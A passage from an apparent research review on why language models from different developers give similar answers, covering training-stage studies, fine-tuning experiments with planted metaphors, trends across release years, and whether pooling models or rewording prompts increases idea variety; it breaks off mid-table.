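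All five models leaned heavily toward digital and technological solutions. Some briefs invited this, such as one about buying train tickets online, but it seems unlikely that an app or a platform would be the best answer to so many different problems. Carichon and colleagues also added unexpected adjectives to the briefs, which made individual ideas more unusual but didn't remove the resemblance between models. Adding facts instead, such as a $500 budget or a town with poor internet access, would better test whether the models default to technology. The study also had no human answers for comparison.

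### Two groups of models in risky choices

Models don't always converge on a single pattern. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles. A typical gamble might offer a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, for an average payoff of $70. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should choose this gamble over a guaranteed $60 but not over a guaranteed $80.

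Ge and colleagues presented three pairs of gambles in many ways. They swapped the order of the options, turned wins into losses, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past results. Each model answered every version ten times. They calculated how strongly the choices of each pair of models correlated across the versions.

The models formed two groups. One contained the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other contained GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers call conversational models. Correlations within each group were above 0.8, and most were about 0.9 or higher. Correlations between the groups were typically about 0.6 or lower. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each had models in both groups, so the kind of model mattered more than the company that made it.

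Models within each group agreed with one another, but for different reasons in the two groups. Reasoning models agreed because they usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always does so. They gave nearly the same answers when the options appeared in the opposite order.

Conversational models had correlations below 0.5 with the same chooser. They failed the reverse test because the order of the options strongly influenced their choices, even though order doesn't change the value of a gamble. They still agreed with one another, apparently because the same irrelevant features of the prompt influenced them in similar ways. High agreement between models can therefore come from good arithmetic in one group and a shared weakness in the other.

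In several open-weight families, a version trained for mathematical reasoning was in the reasoning group, while the ordinary version was in the conversational group. A person who wants a second opinion on a risky choice might therefore learn more from a different kind of model than from the same kind of model made by another company. However, the conversational model's disagreement could come from an error.

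Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for conclusions about advice in general. The gambles have stated payoffs and a simple formula for comparing them, whereas a bakery owner doesn't know the chance that custom cakes will sell. Without a formula, reasoning models might agree less, or they might default to the same answers as other models.

### From recommendations to full plans

These studies show that models from different companies often lean the same way in short recommendations. The tendency is strong when the prompt gives few facts, and in the business study it often persisted when the facts changed. But none of the studies compared complete plans that several models wrote for the same detailed situation. They collected choices between two options, numbers, sentences or short ideas. The relationship and financial studies also collected longer advice, but reduced it to counts of words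 or amounts of money.

Full plans could be more alike than short recommendations if models tend to recommend both sides of a choice, because several models may then produce the same long list of sensible initiatives. Plans could also be less alike, because they contain many decisions that a short recommendation leaves out, including what to do first, how much to spend and when to give up. Two models that both recommend differentiation might differ on all of these. A detailed prompt also gives models more facts, which the financial study suggests they can use.

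A direct test could use two versions of the struggling bakery. In the first, the owner has two years of savings and eight years left on the lease. In the second, the owner has six weeks of cash and the lease ends next month. People who have run small shops would first write down which decisions should differ between the versions. Several models would then draft plans for both, and the researchers would record each plan's first step, its largest expense and its conditions for closing the shop.

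If most plans for both bakeries started with a costly relaunch as a premium brand, the models would share a default regardless of the owner's finances. If the plans for the second bakery all started with the lease and the cash shortage, the agreement would probably reflect the facts. The experienced shop owners should also write their own plans as a baseline, and each model should draft several plans per version to show how much its own drafts vary.

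## Where the shared answers come from and whether models are growing more alike

Models from rival developers could give the same default answers because they learned from much of the same text, because developers trained them in similar ways, or because some learned from the output of others. Patel and colleagues suggest shared text and similar training as reasons why chatbots agree about what is reasonable. They mention large web collections such as Common Crawl, the shared goal of predicting the next token, and overlapping fine-tuning procedures.

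The possible causes make different predictions:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Base models from different developers already favor the same answers |
| Similar post-training | Base models favor different answers, or none strongly, but the assistants made from them agree |
| Training on other models' output | A model moves toward its teacher's answers, including the unusual ones |

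These causes can overlap. The web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a recent base model may have learned other models' answers before its own post-training began.

Researchers have tested what each training stage does, but only on open models whose developers publish copies saved partway through training. Most of these tests use Tulu and OLMo, two model lines from the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their training data private, so any explanation of why GPT, Claude and Gemini agree is an inference from the open models.

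### Shared answers at each training stage

The census of one-word answers is useful for studying training stages because it compares each stage with other companies' models. Parikh ran each of the 96 prompts 20 times on saved copies of open models and counted how often they gave the default answer of the 105 models in the census.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
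|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest increase in all three. Part of the increase only reflects the model learning to answer at all.

To get around this, Parikh looked at the probabilities the models gave to the census's most common answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the default first among these answers in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning left this figure at 68% for OLMo 3.1 32B but raised the default's share of these answers' total probability from 44% to 58%.

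Before any post-training, OLMo usually preferred the same word as the models in the census, which is good evidence that pretraining contributes to similarity between models. A general preference for common words probably can't explain this, because most defaults aren't the most common word in their category. However, Parikh compared only words that the census models had given, and a base model might have preferred a word outside that list.

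At least one default answer seems to have come from fine-tuning. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B for any word, the base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 tries, while the fine-tuned version did so in 27 of 198. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of those involve a made-up tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". Later training cut the word's share of answers from 14% to 2%, so OLMo's history doesn't explain why so many finished models give it.

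For longer answers, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured within-model similarity on 100 Infinity-Chat prompts, with 50 answers per prompt. The scores are average cosine similarities:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
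| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages add only a little. This fits the OLMo models, but in the Tulu models preference optimization added almost 0.10 to the score. Before that step, the Tulu models scored about the same as Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, although the two studies' scores may not be comparable.

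Mostly the same prompts drew the most uniform answers at each training stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between stages. Later training therefore seems to strengthen patterns already visible after fine-tuning.

Qiu and colleagues compared the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 lines, which bears more directly on why different models agree. The cosine distance between the two lines' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell by nearly a third, to 0.172, after preference optimization and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The answers also came to share more sentences and wording, though the two lines increasingly differed in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed a reply. Because one institute built both lines, they may share more training data than models from competing developers would.

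### How much preference optimization adds

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes homogenization mostly to preference optimization. Liu asked models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and collected ten answers to each. Liu counted a question as collapsed if all ten answers were worded similarly enough to form a single group.

| Model | Share of questions with collapsed answers |
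|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, assistant | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, assistant | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, base model | 1.0% |

Post-training made a large difference to Qwen3-14B. The Mistral assistant had the same rate as Qwen's base model, so turning a model into an assistant doesn't always cause this kind of collapse.

To find which stage was responsible, Liu followed Mistral-7B through the training that produced another assistant, Zephyr. None of the 200 questions collapsed for the base model, three did after supervised fine-tuning, and eight did after preference optimization. These counts are small, so they are weak evidence for blaming one stage. The average number of groups among the ten answers fell by about the same amount at both stages, from 9.3 to 8.6 and then to 8.0. In the Tulu 3 line, only one question had collapsed by the end of training.

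Short answers also inflated the collapse rates. In a separate test of Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, 32% of the questions collapsed when Liu limited answers to 40 tokens, but 8% did when the limit was 200. The questions are factual, so some of the agreement is desirable. For example, all ten answers to a question about swallowing watermelon seeds correctly explained that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body.

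The training data may matter as much as the type of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two assistants built from OLMo 3 7B and measured variety by the cosine distance between each model's own answers. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct version used a broader mix of sources and was down 38% at the same point. Preference optimization then removed another 23 percentage points from Instruct but only 4 from Think.

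Both versions ended with a little over a third of the original variety, so broader data affected the timing of the loss more than its size. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model instead of the base model.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. Variety in creative writing, which has no wrong answers to remove, fell by 63%, while an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

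Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a target set of answers moved four models toward that set's level of variety, whether they had started with too little or too much. How repetitive a model becomes should therefore depend on how repetitive its training examples are.

### Planting metaphors in the training data

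Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model its favorite answers or brings out ones it already had. They fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, plus 30 metaphors to teach the format "[topic] is a [image]", where the image is what the metaphor compares the topic to. The 30 metaphors included none of the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and none of the images likely to be popular for them.

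The fine-tuned model wrote 100 metaphors per topic and still clearly favored certain images. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the answers. The tuning data showed the model how to write a metaphor but not which image to choose, so these preferences almost certainly came from pretraining.

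The researchers then trained new versions with one extra metaphor planted for each topic:

| Planted image | What happened |
|---|---|
| The topic's most common image | It made up 48–92% of answers |
| Its sixth most common image | It made up 1–12% of answers |
| A food, such as a sandwich for time | It did not take hold |

A single example was enough to raise the average share of the leading image from 39% to 69%. The failure of the food metaphors is more surprising, because the test prompt was identical to the one in the training data and the model had gone through that data 14 times. Even after being trained on replies to "Write a metaphor about time" that compared time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers.

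The follow-up by Fortier and colleagues shows that their conclusion, that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, is too strong. The model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven planted copies, which made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning examples, though a much larger share of the metaphors. A commercial dataset with millions of examples could easily contain enough river metaphors to create or reinforce a default, especially if another chatbot wrote many of them.

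The experiment also used one small model, one kind of task and far less data than a commercial assistant is trained on. But it shows that fine-tuning a model toward a preference the base model already has is much easier than fine-tuning it away from that preference.

### Base models without fine-tuning

Base models can show similar preferences with no fine-tuning at all. When Fortier and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." at the start made the answers much more uniform. With that addition, three base models gave these leading images:

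| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models favored a shadow as an image for doubt and a bridge for language, which fits the idea that shared pretraining text produces shared answers. They used different images for nostalgia. Their images for hope also differed, but all were sources of light, so a reader might consider them one idea even though a strict count would give three.

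OLMo's base model overwhelmingly compared time to a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from OLMo 3 7B after each stage of post-training all compare it to a river. One sample per stage can't show how often the model still wrote about thieves, but the samples suggest that post-training moved OLMo from one familiar metaphor to the one that most other assistants use.

The prompt also affects the result. A base model used a river in 82% of its metaphors for time after seeing three common metaphors, but in 27% after seeing three less conventional ones. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." is also typical of chatbots. These base models date from 2024 and 2025, so they may have learned from web pages what a chatbot tends to write after it. The models had these preferences before their own post-training, but they may have learned them from text written by earlier chatbots.

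### How both explanations can be partly right

Pretraining and post-training explain slightly different things about the shared answers. Pretraining seems to make a few answers likely, such as a river and a thief, and which one the model gives depends heavily on the prompt. Post-training then makes the model favor the same answer across many wordings of a request.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B 15 random-number tasks, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9 or rolling a die. For each task, they started the model's reply with 100 different phrases, from "drum roll" to "According to my calculations, the number is". The numbers that the base models gave most often changed with the phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, all the phrases gave almost the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's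 distribution for one of the phrases. Later training mostly concentrated the answers on the most common numbers in that distribution.

Samanta and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests across model lines. For each task, they tried 100 phrases on OLMo 2's base model and chose the one whose distribution of answers best matched that of the fine-tuned Tulu 3. The match was close, so Tulu's distribution was already available in a base model with different pretraining. However, choosing the best of 100 phrases makes a match easier to find, and results for random numbers may not extend to tasks like writing business plans. For one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 phrases produced a matching distribution in the base model.

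Even if post-training narrows every model, different models need not end up with the same answers. Here are two invented models that choose between a river, a thief and a candle:

| | Model A: river, thief, candle | Model B: river, thief, candle | Two answers from A match | One answer from each matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 42% | 41% |
| Each strengthens its own favorite | 90%, 8%, 2% | 8%, 90%, 2% | 82% | 14% |
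| Both move to the river | 90%, 8%, 2% | 90%, 8%, 2% | 82% | 82% |

Model A repeats itself equally often in the last two rows, so a study of model A alone couldn't tell those rows apart. The same limit applies to Liu's findings on collapsed questions, Karouzos and colleagues' findings on loss of variety, and Fortier and colleagues' stage-by-stage scores.

An explanation of cross-model similarity also has to show why the models chose the same answer. They could have favored it since pretraining, or similar post-training could have pushed them toward it. The base-model results suggest that pretraining fits the cases of doubt and language, while post-training may fit time. The climate study by Peter and colleagues also points to post-training, since the assistants mentioned renewable energy far more often than the base models did.

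### Learning from other models

Karouzos and colleagues' account of OLMo 3 shows that developers train models on their rivals' output. The Think version was trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct version's data included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If these teacher models shared a default answer, it would have appeared many times in OLMo's training data. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure whether OLMo's open-ended answers became more like those of its teachers, so their account shows how similarity could spread between models but not how much it does.

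Research on model collapse, often cited in this debate, mostly concerns how a single model changes when it is retrained on its own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how repeated retraining of this kind makes common answers more common and eliminates rare ones. Two companies that each did this separately could end up with different answers, like the invented models that each reinforced their own most common answer. The process would make rival models more alike only if they trained on each other's output or on a shared pool such as the web, or if they started with the same most common answer.

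Copying should also lead models to share rare answers, so Parikh looked for these in the census. Models from the same family shared particular unusual words more often than their general habits would predict. Of the 93 models with a relative in the census, 56 matched a relative most closely, compared with about 43 expected. But none of the 5,460 individual pairs stood out once Parikh allowed for those habits. With only 96 categories, a single pair shares too few rare answers for this test to detect much, so the result doesn't rule out copying between companies.

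Post-training can also move a model away from the others. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share their original pretraining, but v3.2 received further training and a new reinforcement learning method. In the census, v3.2 was the third most unusual of the 105 models, with an average surprisal of 3.23 bits, compared with 1.61 for v3-0324. Much of that gap came from more random sampling, since it shrank to about 0.55 bits when Parikh requested a temperature of 0. Even so, models that share pretraining can differ in how conventional their answers are.

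A better test of the causes would train each of two base models on each of two post-training datasets, producing four assistants. If assistants that shared post-training data agreed more than assistants that shared a base model, post-training would be the stronger cause. If a different company's chatbot wrote each dataset, the test would also show how many of a chatbot's defaults pass to models trained on its output. To test the influence of chatbot-written text found on the web, researchers would need base models trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

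### Have models become more alike over time?

Models can be very similar today without having become more similar. They might have been just as alike in 2023, or they might once have been even closer. Three studies compare models from different release dates, and they seem to disagree:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* | 68 models, each with models that other developers released at about the same time, 2023–2026 | embedding distance fell on both sets of prompts |
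| Qiu and colleagues | five open-weight families, with one model per family from each year, 2024–2026 | embedding distance fell, but most measures that changed significantly rose |
| Parikh | 58 models from six developers, each with the whole 2026 census | no overall trend among models of the same tier |

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* covers the longest period, from March 2023 to July 2026. The researchers sorted 68 models from 12 developers into nine release periods and compared models from different developers within each period. On the alternative uses test, the average cosine distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

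The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model represented each developer, and the trend was downward every time. This makes it unlikely that one odd model from a large family caused the result. The test is less informative about the early periods, which contain so few models that the same ones keep recurring. Those models also have the most influence on the slope.

The much larger fall on alternative uses may partly reflect how the study measured it. The researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and didn't control for answer length. If newer models write longer lists or format them the same way, the lists could look more alike even if the ideas are equally varied. The Infinity-Chat figure is a better guide to ordinary requests, and its fall of 0.02 over three years is small.

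Embedding distance between models can also fall because each model repeats itself more. Suppose the average embeddings of two models' answers stay fixed in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the average similarity between answers from the same model rises from 0.64 to 0.81 for both models, the average similarity between answers from different models rises from 0.61 to 0.77. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so it can't separate this effect from models adopting each other's ideas.

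Qiu and colleagues did collect repeated answers, and they found that models had become more self-consistent. Of the 25 measures, 22 changed significantly within models, and distance fell on 17 of those. Between models, 21 changed significantly, and distance rose on 14 of them. Some of the changes in cross-model distance from 2024 to 2026 were:

| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
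| Whole-answer embeddings | −10.0% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | +1.2% |
| Answer length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closing phrases | +169.0% |

Both embedding results therefore suggest that models' answers have become closer in subject and general content. The other measures show that models have come to differ more in vocabulary, length and closing phrases. These findings are compatible, because two answers can cover the same content in increasingly different styles.

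The count of 14 out of 21 gives a habit such as closing with an offer of further help the same weight as the content of the answer, so it shouldn't be used to judge whether ideas are diverging. Only the rise in sentence matching distance suggests that the specific points in answers have moved apart, and the growing difference in length could have caused some of that rise.

Qiu and colleagues also tested significance by resampling the prompts, not the models. Their results are therefore reliable for these 15 models, but there were only five per year, and a different choice of families might show a different trend. The models' sizes changed between years as well.

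Parikh's census measures how far each model is from the pooled answers of the whole 2026 group. It does not measure whether models released in 2023 were less alike than models released in 2026. Newer models from the six main developers at first seemed more conventional, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But newer releases may also come from a different tier, meaning size and price class. Google's series, for example, runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared models only within the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

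Reasoning before answering may also have contributed to the apparent trend. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. If newer models reason by default more often, they will look more conventional even if their underlying preferences haven't changed.

The defaults were stable over a shorter period. Parikh compared July answers from 41 models with their answers in September and October, and the most common answer changed in only 2 of 31 categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects. Overall, the earlier and later answers differed about as little as two random halves of the same data.

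There is no overall trend, but the direction of change differs by company. Newer GPT, Gemini Flash, Grok and larger Qwen models were more conventional than older ones in the same tier. Anthropic's models first moved toward the shared answers, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Several later ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, moved away again, though Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 1.30.

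## Whether more models or different prompts widen the range of ideas

Someone who wants an alternative to river metaphors can try another company's model or change the prompt. Another model helps if it tends to give different answers from the first, and a new prompt can help even when only one model is available.

### Variety within models and between them

If a pool contains equal numbers of answers from two models, its variety can be measured as the chance that two answers drawn at random contain different ideas. This chance equals the average variety within each model plus the variety due to differences between the models. In the invented example below, model A compares time to a river in 80% of its answers and to a thief in 20%.

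| Model B's answers | Average variety within each model | Part due to differences between models | Variety of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| river 80%, thief 20% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| river 20%, thief 80% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| candle 80%, mirror 20% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Model A's own variety is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. In the last row, the pool is 40% river, 10% thief, 40% candle and 10% mirror, so its variety is 1 − (0.4² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.66.

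Model B repeats itself equally often in every row. In the first row, it adds nothing because it tends to give the same answers as model A. In the second row, it makes the thief more common but adds no new idea. The last row is the only one where it adds ideas that model A lacks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also split variety into differences within and between models, using cosine distance on answers from 15 models to plain requests for metaphors on 12 topics. Variety averaged 0.191 within models and was 0.341 for the whole pool, so differences between models supplied the remaining 0.150, or 44%. Some of that 44% is probably style, since some Gemini models often list several metaphors instead of giving one. In the thirteen-language study, answers were also more similar within models (0.857) than across them (0.750).

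Each further model adds less. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a paper on generating varied comments, ties the gain to the chance that two answers come from different models, which is 1 − 1/K when K models contribute equally. The metaphor figures imply that two answers from one model are about 0.195 apart on average and two answers from different models about 0.352 apart. A pool's expected distance would then grow like this:

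| Models in the pool | Expected distance between two answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.34 |

Adding a second model gives half the gain that any number of similar models could give. This gain is an average, though, and rare ideas barely affect it. A tenth model that contributes one excellent new plan may be worth asking even if it hardly changes the average.

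The gain is also measured against the average model in the pool, not the best one. Suppose model A spreads its answers evenly over ten metaphors, one of them a river, and model B always says "river". Model A's variety is 0.9. If model B's answers replace half of model A's, the variety falls to about 0.68.

### Pooling product ideas from four companies

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested pooling on ideas for new college student products that would sell for under $50. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 for 2,000 ideas each, in lists of 100. They drew 25 ideas at random from each model to make a pool of 100, and compared this pool with 100 ideas from each model alone and with ideas from students on a product design course.

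| Source of ideas | Variety (1 minus mean cosine similarity) |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of four models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

The pool scored about 0.03 above the average of its four members but only 0.007 above the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, and the confidence intervals for the pool and GPT-4 Turbo overlap. The pool scored 0.010 below the students, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.022 to 0.002). By this measure, both the pool and GPT-4 Turbo came close to human variety.

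Pooling therefore mostly protected against picking the wrong model. It would have gained 0.081 over using Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone, but almost nothing over using GPT-4 Turbo alone. A manager who hasn't tested the models can't know which case applies, so pooling is still sensible. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't in the pool, scored only 0.495 because unusually many of its ideas were desk organizers.

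The long lists probably made every model's ideas more varied, because a model that has to write 100 ideas must go well past its first few. Most people ask for one idea or a handful. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write a single idea in each of many separate sessions, the variety of its ideas was 0.452, compared with 0.679 for ideas taken from lists. They didn't combine ideas from different companies' models under those conditions, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone asks four chatbots for one idea each.

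Generating more ideas with a single model also widens the range. For each student idea, the researchers measured the distance to the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell by about an eighth, from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 from the closest GPT-4o idea.

The missing ideas may not have been worth finding. In an earlier part of the study, potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas scored higher than the students' on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it. But students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were both more novel and more appealing than the median, so some of the students' extra variety was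 useful. The pooling test measured only variety, so it doesn't show whether the four-model pool contained better products than GPT-4 Turbo's list.

### When a mix of companies did worse

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, found that a mix of models from different companies could do worse than one good model. They wrote 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, and asked models for one idea at a time, including the earlier ideas in each request. Questioning stopped when an idea was too close to an earlier one or too incoherent, and the score was the number of ideas before that point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best individual score, about 35 ideas per question, while GPT-4o scored about 10.

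The researchers then let several models take turns on the same chain:

| Arrangement | Result against the best single model |
|---|---|
| Five highest-scoring models, better ones chosen more often | higher |
| The same five, weaker ones chosen more often | slightly higher |
| Best model from each of five companies, better ones chosen more often | lower |
| Five highest-scoring models all propose an idea, and another model picks one | highest of all |

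Mathur and colleagues conclude that a team needs capable models, not just models from different companies. The stopping rule probably makes this effect stronger. Suppose a strong model has a 3% chance of writing an unacceptable idea at each step and a weak one has a 10% chance. Alone, they would average about 32 and 9 ideas before stopping. If they took equal turns, the chance of failure would average 6.5% per step and the team would average only about 14 ideas, even if the weak model's good ideas were all new. A person can ignore a bad idea and read the next one, so weaker models are less of a drawback for a person than for this team.

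The winning arrangement also generated five candidates for every idea it kept, which gave it an advantage unrelated to mixing models. A fairer comparison would let the best single model write five candidates too, and use the same selector to choose among them. The bar for quality was also low, since an idea counted if an AI judge gave it at least 15 out of 100 for coherence. A longer chain may therefore contain many ideas that a scientist would reject.

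Other tests of pooling differ on how much it adds. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of research papers and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. Similarity between models stayed high, and the researchers conclude that asking several systems adds only a little to asking one repeatedly. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) held the total number of answers fixed and found that combining models increased variety, with larger gains on open-ended questions than on simple ones. Choosing a model separately for each question gave the best results, but that choice was made using the results themselves, and a user would have to guess which model to pick.

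### Prompts that ask for originality

The simplest alternative to adding models is to ask for something less obvious. Wenger and Kenett tried this with the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. Their seven models listed uses for everyday objects under four different system prompts:

| System prompt | Mean distance between models |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.459 |
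| Bland, unoriginal robot | 0.492 |
| Imaginative assistant | 0.503 |
| Imaginative assistant taking a creativity test, with $200 for the top score | 0.576 |
| People, for comparison | 0.738 |

The strongest prompt closed about 42% of the gap with people, and the models' individual originality scores rose from 0.711 to 0.754. Telling the models to be "bland, and soulless" also made their answers differ more from one another, so some of the increase in variety may come from changing the usual prompt rather than from asking for creativity.

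Schaeffer and colleagues ran a larger test on the 15 models and 12 topics described above, with 50 answers per model for each wording. They chose five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" the topic before seeing any results:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original and memorable one without clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
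- telling it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else

All five prompts raised the variety of the pooled answers. The poet prompt raised it the most, from 0.341 to 0.443, and the instruction to avoid other models' answers raised it the least, by about 10%. Answer length doesn't explain this, since the poet prompt produced answers about a quarter shorter than the plain prompt did.

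Most of the gain came from each model repeating itself less. When the researchers compared the direction of each model's average embedding, four of the five rewordings brought the models closer together by 3–12%, and the fifth moved them apart by 4%. This is compatible with the increase Wenger and Kenett found, because the distance between individual answers also grows when each model repeats itself less.

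### Fewer rivers, but not clearly more ideas

Greater distance between embeddings could reflect new ideas or only different wording. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the core ideas in answers to the plain prompt and to two of the rewordings.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet | Avoid other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea's share of classified answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
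| Most common idea's share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The default answer became clearly less common. The effective number of ideas, which accounts for how evenly answers are spread across ideas, rose by about a fifth, but the change varied so much across topics that it wasn't statistically significant. The share of answers that didn't fit any counted idea rose from 20% to about 39–45%.

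These results can fit together because an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers sampled for a topic shared it. Here is an invented set of answers about time:

| Idea | Plain prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| River | 40 | 20 |
| Thief | 20 | 20 |
| Weaver | 20 | 20 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 40 |

The river metaphor's share of the classified answers falls from half to a third, but both columns contain three counted ideas, and the effective number of ideas rises only from 2.8 to 3.0. The count would be the same whether the 40 unclassified answers were new metaphors or muddled ones.

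The rewordings therefore make the default less likely, which helps someone who wants a single metaphor other than the river. It is unclear whether they also produce many ideas that the plain prompt wouldn't have. The researchers also didn't measure quality, and a prompt that demands startling imagery could easily produce startling but bad metaphors. A better test would label every distinct comparison, including those that appear once, and ask readers which ones work.

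### Giving each session a different starting point

All the prompts so far gave every model the same instruction. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* tested whether giving different sessions different instructions produces a wider range of ideas. In the main experiment, 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each suggested ten fitness products. The researchers classified every idea by type of fitness, need met and product form, which allows 810 combinations. For example, a dumbbell set for travelers falls under strength training, convenience and traditional equipment.

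People's ideas covered 208 combinations, and the plain GPT-4o sessions covered 89. When each session took on the persona of a well-known fitness entrepreneur, coverage rose to 164. Randomly chosen ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as for people. The researchers suggest that the well-known entrepreneurs are too closely linked in the training text to lead a model to very different ideas.

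Personas and step-by-step prompting helped in different ways. Personas made the first ideas vary more from session to session. Across ten sessions, those ideas covered about six combinations without a persona and 9.5 with an ordinary one, compared with nine for people. But within a session, the persona kept the model on related themes, and each new idea added fewer new categories (0.88 on average, down from 1.02).

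Step-by-step prompting had the opposite strength. The model first wrote short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then wrote out the ideas. This raised the number of new categories per idea to 1.35 but did little to separate the sessions. For this comparison, the researchers used 83 people or sessions per group:

| Source | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
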